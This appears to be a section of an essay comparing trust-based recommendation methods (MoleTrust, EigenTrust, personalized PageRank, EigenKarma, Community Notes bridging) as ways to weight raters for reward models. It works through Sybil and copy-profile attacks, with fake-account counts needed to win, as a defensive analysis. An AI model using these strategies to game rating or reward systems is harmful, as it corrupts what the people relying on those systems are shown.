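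The advantage shrank as trust extended over more steps. On average, users trusted about 10 people directly. They could reach 400 within two steps, 4,386 within three and 16,334 within four, which is a third of everyone in the data. By the third step, the error for new users was almost the same as when everyone counted equally, so a personal trust score that extends over enough steps works much like pooling.

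Weighting users by PageRank, a global trust score, gave an error of 0.847, slightly worse than weighting everyone equally. Using only the 100 highest-ranked users raised the error to 0.973. A reviewer can earn wide trust by writing well and still have uncommon taste. According to Massa and Avesani, the most trusted reviewers tend to have unusual rating patterns, so they predict other people's ratings badly.

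Two features of the data limit how far these results generalize. In MovieLens, a film dataset in which every user has rated at least 20 films, similarity had an error of 0.730 and equal weights 0.815, so similarity is clearly more accurate than equal weights when each person has given enough ratings. The collection method for the Epinions data also favored trust. A program moved from each user to the people that user trusted, so it could find only people whom someone already trusted. Victor and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.7 trusted people per user across the whole site, far below the 10 in this sample.

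Trusted users and similar users were also mostly different people. The average user had 161 others with enough shared ratings to compare, but only about two of them were among the ten or so people the user trusted. Massa and Avesani tried combining the two kinds of weight, averaging them where both existed and otherwise using whichever was available. Coverage rose, but the error was generally between those of the two methods, because the similar users were poor predictors.

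### Reviewers who divide opinion

PageRank assumes that there is one correct answer to how much a person deserves trust. In 2005, Massa and Avesani tested that assumption in *Controversial Users Demand Local Trust Metrics* by looking for people whom some Epinions users trusted and others blocked. Massa counts 84,601 users about whom at least one person had stated an opinion. For 17,090 of them, about 20%, at least one person disagreed with the rest. Of these, 1,247 had at least ten dissenters, 144 had at least forty, and one had 212.

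No global score can be right for everyone about that last user, because any yes-or-no verdict is wrong for at least 212 people. A personal score can be high for one group and low for the other. Victor and colleagues report that in Massa and Avesani's experiments, MoleTrust estimated trust more accurately than global scores such as eBay's, especially for controversial users.

For the other 80% of users, everyone who had stated an opinion about them agreed, so a single score could suit all the raters and a personal score had little to add. Serious disagreement was also rare. A lone dissenter may just hold a grudge, and only 1.5% of users had ten or more dissenters. Those users were probably prominent, though, since having ten dissenters requires at least twenty people to have judged them.

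At the extremes, global scores can lead to a "tyranny of the majority" and personal scores can create "echo chambers" (Massa and Avesani, 2007, *Trust metrics on controversial users*). *Trust It Forward* (Massa, 2012) explains that a system that weights all views alike may end up as simple majority rule. If it counts only the opinions of similar users, like-minded people may reinforce one another and never meet an outside view.

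Suppose each of the nine raters trusts everyone in their own group and nobody else. Group A then gets X, group B gets Y, and nobody gets the compromise Z. The Epinions experiments could not have detected this problem, because they measured how well a method predicts what people already like, and a method that creates echo chambers does that very well.

Now suppose B1, a rater in group B, also trusts one rater in group A. If trust is copied in full along every chain, with a horizon of three steps, all three B raters reach all six A raters. Their averages then equal the pooled averages, so everyone in group B gets X because B1 trusted one outsider.

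If trust fades with distance, from 1 at one step to 2/3 at two and 1/3 at three, B2's averages are 0.60 for Z, 0.56 for Y and 0.44 for X, so B2 gets the compromise, as do B1 and B3. Other group sizes or a different rate of fading could change the winner, but the rate matters as much as who trusts whom.

### Disputed products and disputed reviews

If most ratings are 5s, the interesting cases are the items people disagree about. Victor, Cornelis and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *A Comparative Analysis of Trust-Enhanced Recommenders for Controversial Items* that the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, can mislead. Take a product with one rating of 1, one of 2, three of 4 and five of 5. Its standard deviation is 1.34, but eight of its ten raters liked it. Another product has one rating of 1, two of 2, three of 3, two of 4 and one of 5. Its ratings are spread across the whole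 scale, yet its standard deviation is only 1.15.

They therefore added another measure, the share of ratings that fall outside the most popular pair of neighboring scores. It is 0.20 for the product most people liked and 0.44 for the other. In Massa's data, 266 products had at least 20 ratings and high values on both measures, and so counted as controversial.

Victor, Cornelis and colleagues, in *Trust- and Distrust-Based Recommendations for Controversial Reviews*, applied nearly the same criteria to a larger Epinions dataset, in which 163,634 users had rated how helpful reviews were, and found 1,416 controversial reviews. The table gives both sets' average error and root mean squared error (RMSE), which penalizes large errors more heavily.

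| Method | Products: coverage | Error | RMSE | Reviews: coverage | Error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item's average rating | 100% | 1.35 | 1.51 | 100% | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| Similarity | 81% | 1.34 | 1.58 | 94% | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| Direct trust | 40% | 1.32 | 1.65 | 63% | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| Trust up to two steps | 76% | 1.32 | 1.56 | 88% | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Trust first, then similarity | 84% | 1.32 | 1.57 | 94% | 0.94 | 1.11 |

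Personalizing barely helped for products. All five average errors are within 0.03 of each other, and the plain average has the lowest RMSE. This is disappointing because disputed products are where trust should help. Massa and Avesani had found a larger gain on controversial items, with an error of 1.425 for direct trust, 1.515 for similarity and 1.741 for counting everyone equally. But they defined controversial items by standard deviation alone, with no minimum number of ratings. Even in their data, extending trust to two steps raised the error to 1.618, worse than similarity.

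For reviews, personal methods did much better than the plain average, and direct trust had the lowest typical error. People in that dataset had given about 150 ratings each, compared with 13 in Massa's, so any personal method had more data to use. However, direct trust made more large mistakes than similarity. Victor and colleagues suspect that its predictions often rested on very few trusted people, perhaps only one, and one person can be badly wrong. Using trust where it existed and similarity elsewhere gave the best RMSE, but it was only 0.02 better than similarity alone.

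A smaller system showed a similar pattern. FilmTrust, a film site built by Jennifer Golbeck, let users rate their trust in each other's taste from 1 to 10. Victor and colleagues report that her trust-based method was no better in general than a plain average or collaborative filtering, but was significantly more accurate for users who disagreed with a film's average rating. Trust seems to help when someone's opinion is unusual, which isn't the case for most people most of the time.

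Block lists were of limited help. Victor and colleagues tried treating a distrusted person's rating as evidence for the opposite, an idea that also appears in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, and the error on controversial reviews rose from 0.87 to 0.97. People on Epinions blocked reviewers for being offensive or inaccurate, and an inaccurate reviewer isn't reliably wrong. Blocks worked better as a way to remove people who had been mistakenly included through two-step trust, which cut that method's error from 0.99 to 0.93.

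That kind of cleanup needs a rule for passing distrust along, and researchers disagree about what the rule should be. If Ana distrusts Ben and Ben distrusts Cora, Ana might reasonably trust Cora, distrust her too, or ignore Ben altogether. Victor and colleagues excluded friends' enemies and enemies' friends, accepting that this would shut out some people unfairly. A later paper, *Enhancing the trust-based recommendation process with explicit distrust* (Victor, Verbiest and colleagues, 2013), found that a new algorithm using stated distrust predicted Epinions review ratings more accurately than its trust-only counterpart.

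### What would carry over to reward models

Most of this evidence comes from one website. O'Doherty, Jouili and Van Roy note in *Trust-Based Recommendation* that few public datasets include trust statements, which has limited most studies to a single dataset. They tried to broaden the evidence with film and dating data, but had to infer the trust links from what people had rated, so those links are really a measure of similarity.

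Similarity-based recommendation has also improved since 2007. In these experiments, it could compare two people only if they had rated the same items. Recommenders that learn a few shared tastes, as the reward model LoRe does, can compare people with no items in common, so much of the coverage gap may have closed. *Learning to Recommend with Trust and Distrust* criticized the older trust methods in 2009 as rules of thumb that scaled badly, because most of them had to compute a score for every pair of users. Large platforms still use social links, as in Meta's *ConnectionMind* in 2026, but people who link to a friend aren't saying that they trust the friend's judgment. The Epinions results can't show whether explicit statements of trust would improve a modern recommender.

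A chatbot's new responses have no ratings to average, so a developer would have to combine the raters' fitted reward functions instead, as the section on individual reward models suggested. The experiments suggest that this would be worthwhile for users with few ratings of their own and on questions that divide people. In other cases, counting everyone equally would be hard to improve on.

Raters would also need some basis for trusting one another. Epinions users could read signed reviews and see who explained things well. A person who clicks on the better of two chatbot answers leaves nothing for others to read, so a rating project would have to publish raters' choices or ask for their reasons.

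### Copied profiles

Trust has a clearer advantage against manipulation. Under collaborative filtering, an attacker can copy Ana's ratings into a new account, and the system will then treat that account as the user most similar to her. It will probably recommend to her whatever else the account rates highly. Massa and Avesani call this the copy-profile attack.

The correction for people's averages can make the attack stronger. Correlation measures whether two people's ratings rise and fall together, so an attacker can copy someone's ratings but lower each by two points, turning 3 to 5 into 1 to 3, and still match perfectly. If the fake account's average is 2, its 5 for the advertised product counts as three points above average, while a 5 from an honest reviewer with an average of 4 counts as only one.

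Copying Ana's profile fails when the weights come from stated trust, because a matching profile doesn't create a statement of trust from her. The attacker can make a thousand copies, but none will count until Ana, or someone within her horizon, vouches for one.

The protection depends on people stating their trust themselves. Some systems instead compute trust from ratings, for example by checking how often an account's past ratings would have predicted Ana's correctly. A copied profile passes that check easily. *Is Trust Robust?* studies attacks on computed trust and proposes building it only from profiles selected for qualities such as age, diversity and reliability. The best version of this method reduced the attack's effect on the predicted rating by 75%. But an attacker who prepares accounts a year in advance can meet an age requirement.

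### One mistaken vouch

People who state whom they trust can still trust the wrong account by mistake. Suppose each of group A's six raters trusts the other five, and A6 also trusts F1, a fake account that has posted some sensible reviews. F1 trusts six more fakes. A1 has never heard of any of the fakes and asks for a recommendation with a horizon of three.

A6 is one step from A1, F1 is two steps away, and the other six fakes are three steps away. Only A6 has given F1 a trust score, and it gave full trust, so F1's average is 1. Only F1 has scored the other six, so their averages are also 1. All seven fakes therefore pass the 0.6 threshold. Counting A1, thirteen raters now have full weight, and seven of them are fake.

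| Response | Average for A1 | Average for B1 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6/13 = 0.46 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 3.6/13 = 0.28 | 0.6 |
| W (the advertisement) | 7/13 = 0.54 | 0 |

The advertisement wins for A1 and for everyone else in group A. (Subtracting each rater's average, as in Massa and Avesani's formula, gives the same winner.) Group B is unaffected because nobody in it trusts anyone in A. Under pooling, the same seven fakes made the advertisement win for all nine raters. Personal trust limits the damage to people connected to the mistake, but for those people the fakes have an even larger share of the vote.

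The averaging rule allows this because it ignores raters who haven't vouched for an account. Five of A's six raters never vouched for F1, and that doesn't lower its score. One careless vouch here admits seven accounts and could have admitted seven hundred, whereas one careless signature in PGP would have admitted one fake key.

If A2 had put F1 on a block list, the average would fall, leaving A1's trust in F1 at 0.5. That is below the threshold, so all seven fakes would lose their influence over A1. But somebody has to notice the fake first, and A6 would remain exposed because direct trust takes priority over other people's opinions. A shorter horizon also helps. At two steps, A1 reaches only F1, and X wins by 6/7 to 1/7, but A6 still gets the advertisement. The shorter horizon also cut coverage for new users on Epinions from 42% to 25%.

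If trust fades with distance, the attacker needs more fake accounts, but the attack can still work. With the equal steps used earlier, the seven fakes have a combined weight of 2.67 for A1, against 6 for the honest raters, so X wins. But each additional fake adds a third, so the attacker can win with 18 fakes instead of seven, and fake accounts cost almost nothing. To stop the attack, a rule has to limit the total trust that can pass through A6's one mistake, however many accounts are behind it. Rules that divide trust among its recipients try to do this.

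## EigenTrust and EigenKarma: spreading trust and keeping fake accounts out

EigenTrust, an algorithm for file-sharing networks, is the best-known rule that divides trust among its recipients. Each person has a fixed amount of trust to give, so an attacker who creates more accounts only splits the same amount among more of them.

### One score for everyone, from a trusted seed

In the early 2000s, people on file-sharing networks downloaded files from strangers' computers, and many of the files were decoys. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed scoring the users instead of the files, since an attacker can produce bad files without limit.

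1. Each user $i$ counts the good downloads they have had from user $j$ and subtracts the bad ones, which gives $s_{ij}$.
2. The algorithm sets negative totals to zero and rescales the rest, so that each user's trust in others adds up to 1:
$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}$$
3. To judge a stranger $k$, user $i$ asks their contacts and weights each answer by their trust in that contact:
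$$t_{ik} = \sum_j c_{ij}\,c_{jk}$$
4. User $i$ then asks the contacts' contacts, and so on, until the scores stop changing.

The rescaling prevents an attacker from handing out unlimited trust. It also loses information, because a stranger and someone who has sent ten bad files both get zero.

As long as chains of trust connect everybody, the asker's own opinions stop affecting the scores after enough rounds of questions. The result is a global trust score that is the same whoever starts asking. A milder version of this effect appeared on Epinions, where predictions at three steps were about as accurate as counting everyone equally.

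There is a problem with letting trust circulate indefinitely. Fakes that trust only one another never pass any of it back, so whatever leaks to them stays there, and in the end they hold it all. EigenTrust therefore returns a share $a$ of the trust to a trusted seed in every round:

$$t^{(n+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{T}t^{(n)} + a\,p$$

Here $t^{(n)}$ lists everyone's scores after $n$ rounds, $C$ is the table of the $c_{ij}$, and $p$ divides the returned trust among a few "pre-trusted" users, such as the network's founders. We can also picture a walker who follows trust links from person to person and jumps back to the seed with probability $a$ at each step. A person's score is the share of time the walker spends with them. Someone who trusts nobody counts as trusting the seed, so Dev, who had no links and therefore no personal scores in the first section's example, would get the seed's scores.

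How much trust fake accounts get depends heavily on where the walker restarts. The PageRank formula in the first section gives every account the same starting trust, which is equivalent to restarting at a random account. With nine honest raters and seven fakes, the fakes start with 7/16 of the trust and keep it all, so the advertisement W gets at least 0.44 and X gets at most 0.38. If the walker restarts only at honest people, new accounts start with no trust.

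### Restarting at the person who asks

The score becomes personal if the walker returns to the person asking for it instead of to a shared seed. *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems* (Andersen, Borgs and colleagues, 2008) calls this personalized PageRank.

Take the mistaken vouch from the last section. Each of group A's six raters trusts the other five, and A6 also trusts F1, a fake account linked to six more. A1 hands out one unit of trust, a fifth to each of the other five members. Everyone then passes on half of whatever trust reaches them, split equally among the people they trust. (This is the first section's personal score with $\beta = 0.5$.)

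In the first round A6 receives 0.2 and passes on 0.1 in six equal parts, so F1 gets 0.017. Later rounds bring F1's total from A6 to 0.03. The fakes can at most pass that amount among themselves, halving it each time, so their combined total is at most 0.03 + 0.015 + 0.0075 + … = 0.06, however many fakes there are.

| Who receives A1's trust | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (trust that comes back) | 0.17 | 9% |
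| Each of A2 to A5 | 0.35 | 18% |
| A6 | 0.36 | 18% |
| All fakes together | 0.06 | 3% |
| Group B | 0 | 0% |

When ratings are weighted by this trust, X scores 0.97 for A1 and the advertisement scores 0.03. Under MoleTrust, the advertisement won with 0.54. Even A6, who made the mistake, is now fairly safe, because the fakes get 18% of A6's trust and X still wins easily. If all six raters vouched for one fake each, the fakes' share would be 29%. The fakes would need three mistaken vouches from every member to outweigh the group.

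So the damage depends on how many mistaken vouches there are and who makes them. If A1 herself vouches for a fake account, the fakes get six times as much of her trust as they would if A6 made the same mistake. An attacker who knows where trust starts will try to fool that person first. In EigenTrust the pre-trusted users can stay anonymous, and in simulations they rarely had the highest scores, so an attacker couldn't easily pick them out.

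Weighting raters' fitted reward functions by these scores would put the same cap on the fake accounts' influence, except over any functions that all users share, as in LoRe. A trust-weighted median would do better than an average, keeping W at 0 here.

### Attackers who behave well

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on small simulated networks with three pre-trusted users each. When 40% of users were malicious and vouched only for one another, 87% of downloads were bad without trust scores, compared with about 10% with them. Honest users' mistakes alone would make 5% of downloads bad.

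Attackers did better by sending some good files. In a network of 73 users, 20 of them malicious, they did the most damage with this strategy when they sent good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad. They got more bad downloads per good upload by splitting into two groups. One group sent only good files and used the trust it earned to vouch for the other, which sent only bad ones. For 500 good uploads, this produced about 5,000 bad downloads, twice as many as when each attacker sent both kinds of file.

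These spies exploit the design's assumption that people who provide good files are also honest about whom to trust. Like MoleTrust, EigenTrust uses one number for both kinds of trust, so a spy can gain the power to vouch for others by uploading good files.

Attackers can also exploit the way the system treats newcomers. New users start with zero trust, so the simulated network sent 10% of downloads to users with none, to give them a chance to earn some. An attacker with thousands of new accounts could take nearly all of those downloads, leaving almost none for honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new account solve a puzzle, such as reading distorted text, but this is a weak barrier now that AI models can read it too.

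The scores can also be unstable without any attack. In a test with 20 honest users, everyone downloaded from the most trusted user who had the file. Whoever got an early lead attracted more downloads, earned more trust, and was on course to supply almost everything. A different user led in each run. Choosing sources at random, in proportion to their trust, largely fixed the problem and blocked bad files just as well. A rating site that shows the most trusted raters' reviews first could easily create an accidental leader in the same way.

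### Why some starting point is necessary

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a cleverer formula could not do without a seed. In the definitions given by Loiseau (2016) in *Network Economics*, a score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that swapping two people's places in the graph swaps their scores. It is rank-Sybilproof if nobody can climb the ranking by creating fake accounts. No symmetric score is rank-Sybilproof, apart from useless ones such as one that gives everybody the same number.

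The idea behind the proof is to copy the whole graph. Suppose Cora ranks above an attacker. The attacker creates a fake account for every person in the network and links the fakes to one another as the real people are linked. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of links, which is the same in both halves, so the attacker now controls a fake Cora that scores as much as the real one. The theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one account.

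An attacker can copy the pattern around a trusted seed but can't make trust start from the copy, so the seed breaks the symmetry between the real network and the fake one. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls full personalization necessary for a Sybilproof system. That seems too strong, since a single seed shared by everyone also breaks the symmetry. A system can resist fakes and still give each account one global score, provided people accept the seed.

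Some scores that start from a fixed person do guarantee a limit on fake accounts' scores. One treats each vouch as a pipe with limited capacity and scores a person by the maximum flow that can reach them from the start. If each vouch by a member of group A has a capacity of 1, A2's score as seen from A1 is 5, with one unit arriving directly and one through each of the other four members. Any flow to the fakes must pass through the single vouch from A6 to F1, so none of them can score more than 1, however they vouch for each other.

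Loiseau reports that maximum flow is value-Sybilproof but not rank-Sybilproof, meaning that fake accounts can't raise an attacker's score but can raise their rank. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe it as both. A small example supports Loiseau. Ana sends 2 units of trust to Ben and 1 to Cora, and both pass them on to Gus, so Gus scores 3 and Ben scores 2. If Ben stops vouching for Gus and has a fake account that nobody trusts do it instead, Gus drops to 1 and Ben, still at 2, overtakes him.

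PathRank, which scores people by the best single chain from the start, has both properties. If Gus ranks above Ben, Gus's best chain doesn't run through Ben, so Ben can't break it. But the rule ignores how many people vouch for someone, and a single mistaken vouch gives a fake account as good a score as an honest person at the same distance.

Neither guarantee is enough for counting votes. Under maximum flow, each fake scores at most 1, but all the fakes can score 1 at the same time, so 26 of them outvote the other five members of group A, who have 25 points between them. The fakes' votes have to share the capacity. If A1 collects all the votes through the same pipes at once, only one fake vote can get past A6.

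Stannat and colleagues propose a test that detects this. They compare the total an attacker gains with the honest work the attacker did to earn it, and call an attack strongly beneficial if that ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds fakes. Maximum flow fails this test. Personalized PageRank passes if we measure the gain in trust, because the total is fixed, but it can fail if we measure the favors that trust brings. An attacker can link an account to one fake that sends all its trust back. In the example, that raises F1's score by a third. With $\beta = 0.8$, the typical value from the first section, the score would nearly triple. That could get F1 chosen over an honest user, although the fakes' combined share stays capped.

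Because full protection is so hard, some designers aim only to keep the attacker's gain small, which they call Sybil tolerance. They start trust from a seed and discount it with distance, with age, and for accounts that depend on a single path. The single-path discount is meant to limit the damage from the mistaken vouch, because every route from A1 to the fakes goes through A6. Halving the trust of such accounts would cut the fakes' share from 3% to 1.5%, but it would also halve the trust of an honest newcomer with one friend.

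### Stopping at the first opinion

Andersen and colleagues asked which rules of this kind make sense in general. In their model, some people vote yes or no on an item, and the system recommends yes, no or neither to everyone else, based on whom they trust. The paper proposes five conditions:

- **Symmetry:** names don't matter, and the rule treats yes and no alike. (This doesn't rule out Sybilproofness, because the person asking still has a special place.)
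- **Positive response:** if the recommendation is neutral and the user adds a link to a new yes voter, it becomes yes.
- **Independence:** the rule ignores people whom the user's chains of trust don't reach, and it ignores whom the voters themselves trust.
- **Neighborhood consensus:** if all the contacts of an undecided person vote yes, counting that person as a yes voter changes nothing for others.
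- **Transitivity:** if a user sides with one group over a second, and with the second over a third, the user sides with the first over the third.

No rule meets all five, although any four are possible. The paper gives an example, separate from the proof, to show why transitivity causes trouble. Ana trusts Ben, Cora and Gus equally. Ben trusts Cora, Cora trusts Gus, and Gus trusts Ben. If Ben and Cora disagree and Gus has no opinion, Gus defers to Ben, so Ben's side wins two to one. By the same reasoning, Cora beats Gus when Ben has no opinion, and Gus beats Ben when Cora has none. Each step is reasonable, but together they make Ana's ranking of her contacts circular.

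Andersen and colleagues prefer to give up transitivity. They instead require that a user can replace a link to an undecided person with links to that person's contacts, and that someone's trust in one contact matters only relative to their trust in others. Only one rule then remains, in which a walker starts at the user, follows trust links at random and stops at the first person who has voted. The system recommends whichever vote the walker is more likely to reach.

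Under this rule, a group that wants a yes recommendation also can't gain by inventing accounts or links. It can do no better than to vote yes and report its trust honestly, because it can't influence the walker before it arrives, and once it arrives, the group does best by stopping it with a yes vote. Personalized PageRank lacks this property because its walker continues past voters, so a voter can gain by changing whom they trust.

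In the example, if A2 to A6 have all voted, a walker from A1 stops at one of them and never reaches a fake. If A6 hasn't voted, the walker ends at a fake one time in 29. The drawback is that once A1's own contacts have opinions, the opinions of anyone further away are ignored, so she may end up relying on very few people, though the Epinions data suggest that direct contacts are the most useful ones.

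The rule needs adapting for reward models because a fitted reward function returns a score for any response. Every rater would count as having an opinion, and the walker would always stop after one step. A developer could avoid this by treating raters as undecided on subjects they have never rated. *Group Recommendations* (Lev and Tennenholtz, 2017) extends the same approach to choosing one answer for a whole group, including people with and without opinions, where impossibility results arise again.

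### Honest outsiders look like fakes

All these methods identify fake accounts as those with many links to one another and few to the seed, but plenty of honest people's accounts also fit that description. Viswanath and colleagues concluded in 2010 that defenses of this kind in effect detect the community around the seed.

To see why, suppose A2 vouches for B1, just as A6 vouched for F1. Group B's three raters trust one another, and so do the fakes. Each group gets 0.058 of the two units in circulation, or 2.9%. The numbers must match because each group depends on one link from a member with six links. The graph contains no information that could separate the two groups, so any cutoff low enough to admit group B would also admit the fakes.

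One reply is to place seeds in several communities. If the walker restarts at A1 half the time and at B1 the other half, Z wins with about 0.6, while X and Y get about 0.5 each. X wins if A1 is the only seed, and Y wins if B1 is. The outcome here therefore depends on which seeds someone chooses. Using both seeds gives group B half the weight, although it has a third of the honest raters. Whoever picks the seeds also has to know that group B is real, which they were supposed to learn from the graph.

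More links between communities would also help. If each of A's raters vouched for one of B's, and nobody vouched for a fake, group B would get 29% of A1's trust, close to its share of the population. But people who speak another language or joined recently can't easily collect vouches from the core, and an attacker with plausible profiles might collect them faster.

Personal scores are the best answer. When B1 asks, trust starts from B1, so group B doesn't need anyone else's recognition to be well served. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes are incompatible. The protocol is for deciding whom to interact with. It limits the damage from each malicious user, so an attacker with many accounts might still do a lot of harm. Personal scores can't help a developer who wants one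 reward for everybody, because a single reward needs shared weights, which need a shared seed.

### EigenKarma: upvotes as trust

Volunteers in Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that supports AI safety research, built a personal version of this idea for online communities. *EigenKarma* (Karlsson, 2023) presents it as a replacement for the usual upvote totals. Users upvote posts as usual, and each upvote counts as a small sign of trust in the post's author, which then spreads to the people that author has upvoted. A profile shows the karma that the viewer's own trust network has given that person, rather than a global score, so upvotes from strangers or bots outside that network add nothing, however many there are.

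The plan included uses beyond sorting posts. For example, a grantmaker could start the trust from researchers in one field and see which applicants score highly. The system ran as a website and a bot for the chat service Discord, and Superlinear Prizes, Apart Research and a few other communities tried it.

Readers quickly objected that liking a person's writing doesn't mean trusting their votes, which is the weakness that EigenTrust's spies exploited. Someone may write excellent posts but upvote silly jokes. Most upvotes also come from people who rarely post, so they would earn little trust even if their judgment was good. The developers replied that, in their experience, people who share poor material also tend to write it, but they accepted that they didn't know how strong the link was. It could be measured by checking how often users like what their favorite authors have upvoted, but Karlsson's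 post reports no such results.

One reader suggested giving trust to people who upvoted the same posts earlier, which would reward good judges who never write anything. But another reader pointed out that a bot can gain this trust by upvoting everything the moment it appears, a low-effort version of the copied profiles on Epinions.

Counting upvotes also favors prolific authors. A user who upvotes 20 of one author's 200 posts and all five of another's would give the first author four times as much trust. Using the percentage of posts upvoted instead would treat five out of five the same as 50 out of 50. A standard correction adds one imaginary upvote and one imaginary pass to each record, which gives 10% for 20 out of 200, 86% for five out of five and 98% for 50 out of 50. The system would then need to know which posts each user had read and passed over.

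Trust also differs by subject. One reader didn't want upvotes for an author's mathematics to become indirect support for that author's Buddhism. The developers were experimenting with several kinds of upvote, such as one for programming skill and another for research ability, but weren't sure whether users would find this too complicated. Their worry was reasonable, since PGP failed partly because few people wanted to set trust levels by hand. An AI developer might avoid the extra work by sorting prompts into subjects automatically and keeping a separate trust graph for each.

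EigenKarma's developers argued that anyone trying to game the system has to earn a user's trust by doing things that user finds valuable. The EigenTrust simulations suggest that this requirement is too weak to prevent gaming, since each good upload by a spy allowed about ten bad downloads.

### Bubbles and shared knowledge

The most common objection to EigenKarma was that people would see only what their own side liked. Karlsson said that Twitter's algorithm uses likes to maximize the time people spend on the site, while EigenKarma lets users decide what to do with their trust graph. He guessed that it would weaken some of the incentives for tribal behavior, but he wasn't sure. He also doubted that bubbles were a serious problem in the communities likely to use it.

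Dividing trust holds back outside opinions for the same reason that it holds back fake accounts, because both arrive through a few links. Suppose B1 trusts B2, B3 and one rater in group A, B2 and B3 trust only their own group, and everyone passes on half as before. Group A then has 38% of B1's trust, and Y beats the compromise Z by only 0.63 to 0.60. For B2, who trusts no one in group A directly, group A's share is 13% and Y wins by 0.88 to 0.60. In the last section, where trust faded with distance but was not divided, a link like B1's gave all of group B the compromise. A developer can relax the rule to let in more outside opinion, but each mistaken vouch would then do more harm.

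Readers also worried about losing common knowledge. A public total lets everyone see what the community values, but they lose that shared reference if each user sees different numbers. The developers answered that a forum could publish scores computed from its founders' or moderators' trust. They already ran a similar system in at least one Discord community, and it also prevented a sudden crowd of newcomers from quickly changing the culture. But this is EigenTrust's global score with the moderators as the trusted seed, so anyone unknown to the moderators' circle initially looks the same as a fake account.

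Personal scores are compatible in a weaker sense than a shared ranking. Two users can understand why their numbers differ, since each can trace the trust back to people they upvoted. They can also expect some stability. When everyone passes on half, moving 10% of a user's direct trust shifts at most about 13% of that user's total trust from some people to others. Trust in a given stranger could still change by more than 20%, the limit one reader asked about, because it would fall to zero if it all came through the person dropped.

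Making trust traceable reduces privacy. Someone could open a new account, upvote one person, and see roughly whom that person trusts, because all of the new account's trust flows through that person. For a chatbot the leak could be worse, since the trust graph might reveal whose advice a user follows on health or politics. Restricting access to the scores would help, but the chatbot's answers would still reveal some of this information.

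In 2023 the lead developer was looking for $75,000 to work on EigenKarma full-time for a year. A later comment on LessWrong, the forum where Karlsson had presented it, called the project "basically abandoned". The trials produced no published comparison with ordinary karma, so the system's failure to spread is weak evidence about whether personal trust would have given people better recommendations.

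## Community Notes: approval from people who usually disagree

Some decisions can't be tailored to each person. For example, when a fact-check appears under a post on the social network X (formerly Twitter), every reader sees the same text. In X's Community Notes program, volunteers write short notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), an early version used a simple majority threshold, but X now publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other support it. Meta, TikTok and Google have started similar programs.

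The general name for this approach is bridging. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) opens with the writer Chris Bail's idea of a platform where people gain status by appealing to both parties rather than by cleverly attacking the opposing one. *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a policy brief from the Ash Center, warns that letting users choose their own ranking systems would still reward divisive posts unless those systems used bridging. The same worry applies to personal trust scores, which in the earlier examples often gave each group its own favorite instead of the compromise.

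### Separating quality from viewpoint

Raters mark a note "Helpful" (1), "Somewhat Helpful" (0.5) or "Not Helpful" (0). The algorithm predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who likes most notes.
- $i_n$ is the note's quality, the part of its appeal that doesn't depend on who is rating.
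- $f_u f_n$ is the rater's viewpoint times the note's viewpoint. It is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

The algorithm works out raters' viewpoints from their past ratings alone, by placing people who tend to agree near one another on a line. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, note that this line closely follows political ideology, with left-leaning raters at negative values and right-leaning raters at positive ones. X shows a note if its quality score is above 0.40.

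The algorithm chooses all these numbers together to minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty that grows as the numbers move away from zero. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the weight of that penalty as 0.15 for quality and 0.03 for viewpoints. Because the weight is five times as large for quality, the algorithm attributes a good rating to quality only to the extent that shared viewpoint can't explain it.

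Once each rater's leniency and viewpoint are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a line through its ratings, with the raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at zero is the note's quality. The table shows the result for a note with an average number of ratings, assuming every rater has typical leniency and a viewpoint of either −0.5 or +0.5.

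| Ratings of the note | Share "Helpful" | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides approve | 100% | 0.57 |
| 80% of each side approve | 80% | 0.40 |
| Only one side rates it, and all approve | 100% | 0.28 |
| One side has 90% of the raters and approves; the other rejects | 90% | 0.19 |
| The sides are equal; one approves and the other rejects | 50% | 0.14 |

A note with 80% approval on each side reaches the threshold, while a note with unanimous approval from only one side falls well short. Even an unlimited number of approving ratings from that same side would raise its score only from 0.28 to 0.29.

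The protection is weaker against mild partisans. If the approving raters were at 0.3 instead of 0.5, their unanimous support would give the note a score of 0.41, enough to pass. X has a separate rule for such cases, which requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side of the line.

Li and Bakker point out that notes with few ratings also score lower. The penalty on quality is the same no matter how many ratings a note has, so a few good ratings aren't enough to outweigh it.

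### Passing for both sides

The example of the nine raters from the first section shows what this protects against. A simple version of bridging uses the lower of the two group averages as the score. In this example, the attacker's seven fake accounts give the advertisement W a 1 and everything else a 0.

| Fake accounts | Score of Z (the compromise) | Score of W (the advertisement) |
|---|---|---|
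| None | 0.60 | 0 |
| Seven posing as group A | 0.28 | 0 |
| Four posing as A, three as B | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Responses X and Y score 0 in every row. If all seven fakes pose as members of A, the advertisement still has no support in B and the attack fails. If they split between A and B, the advertisement wins. Six fakes would be enough, with three in each group, one fewer than the attacker needed under pooling. So bridging is a good defense only if it is hard for an attacker to pass fakes off as members of both groups.

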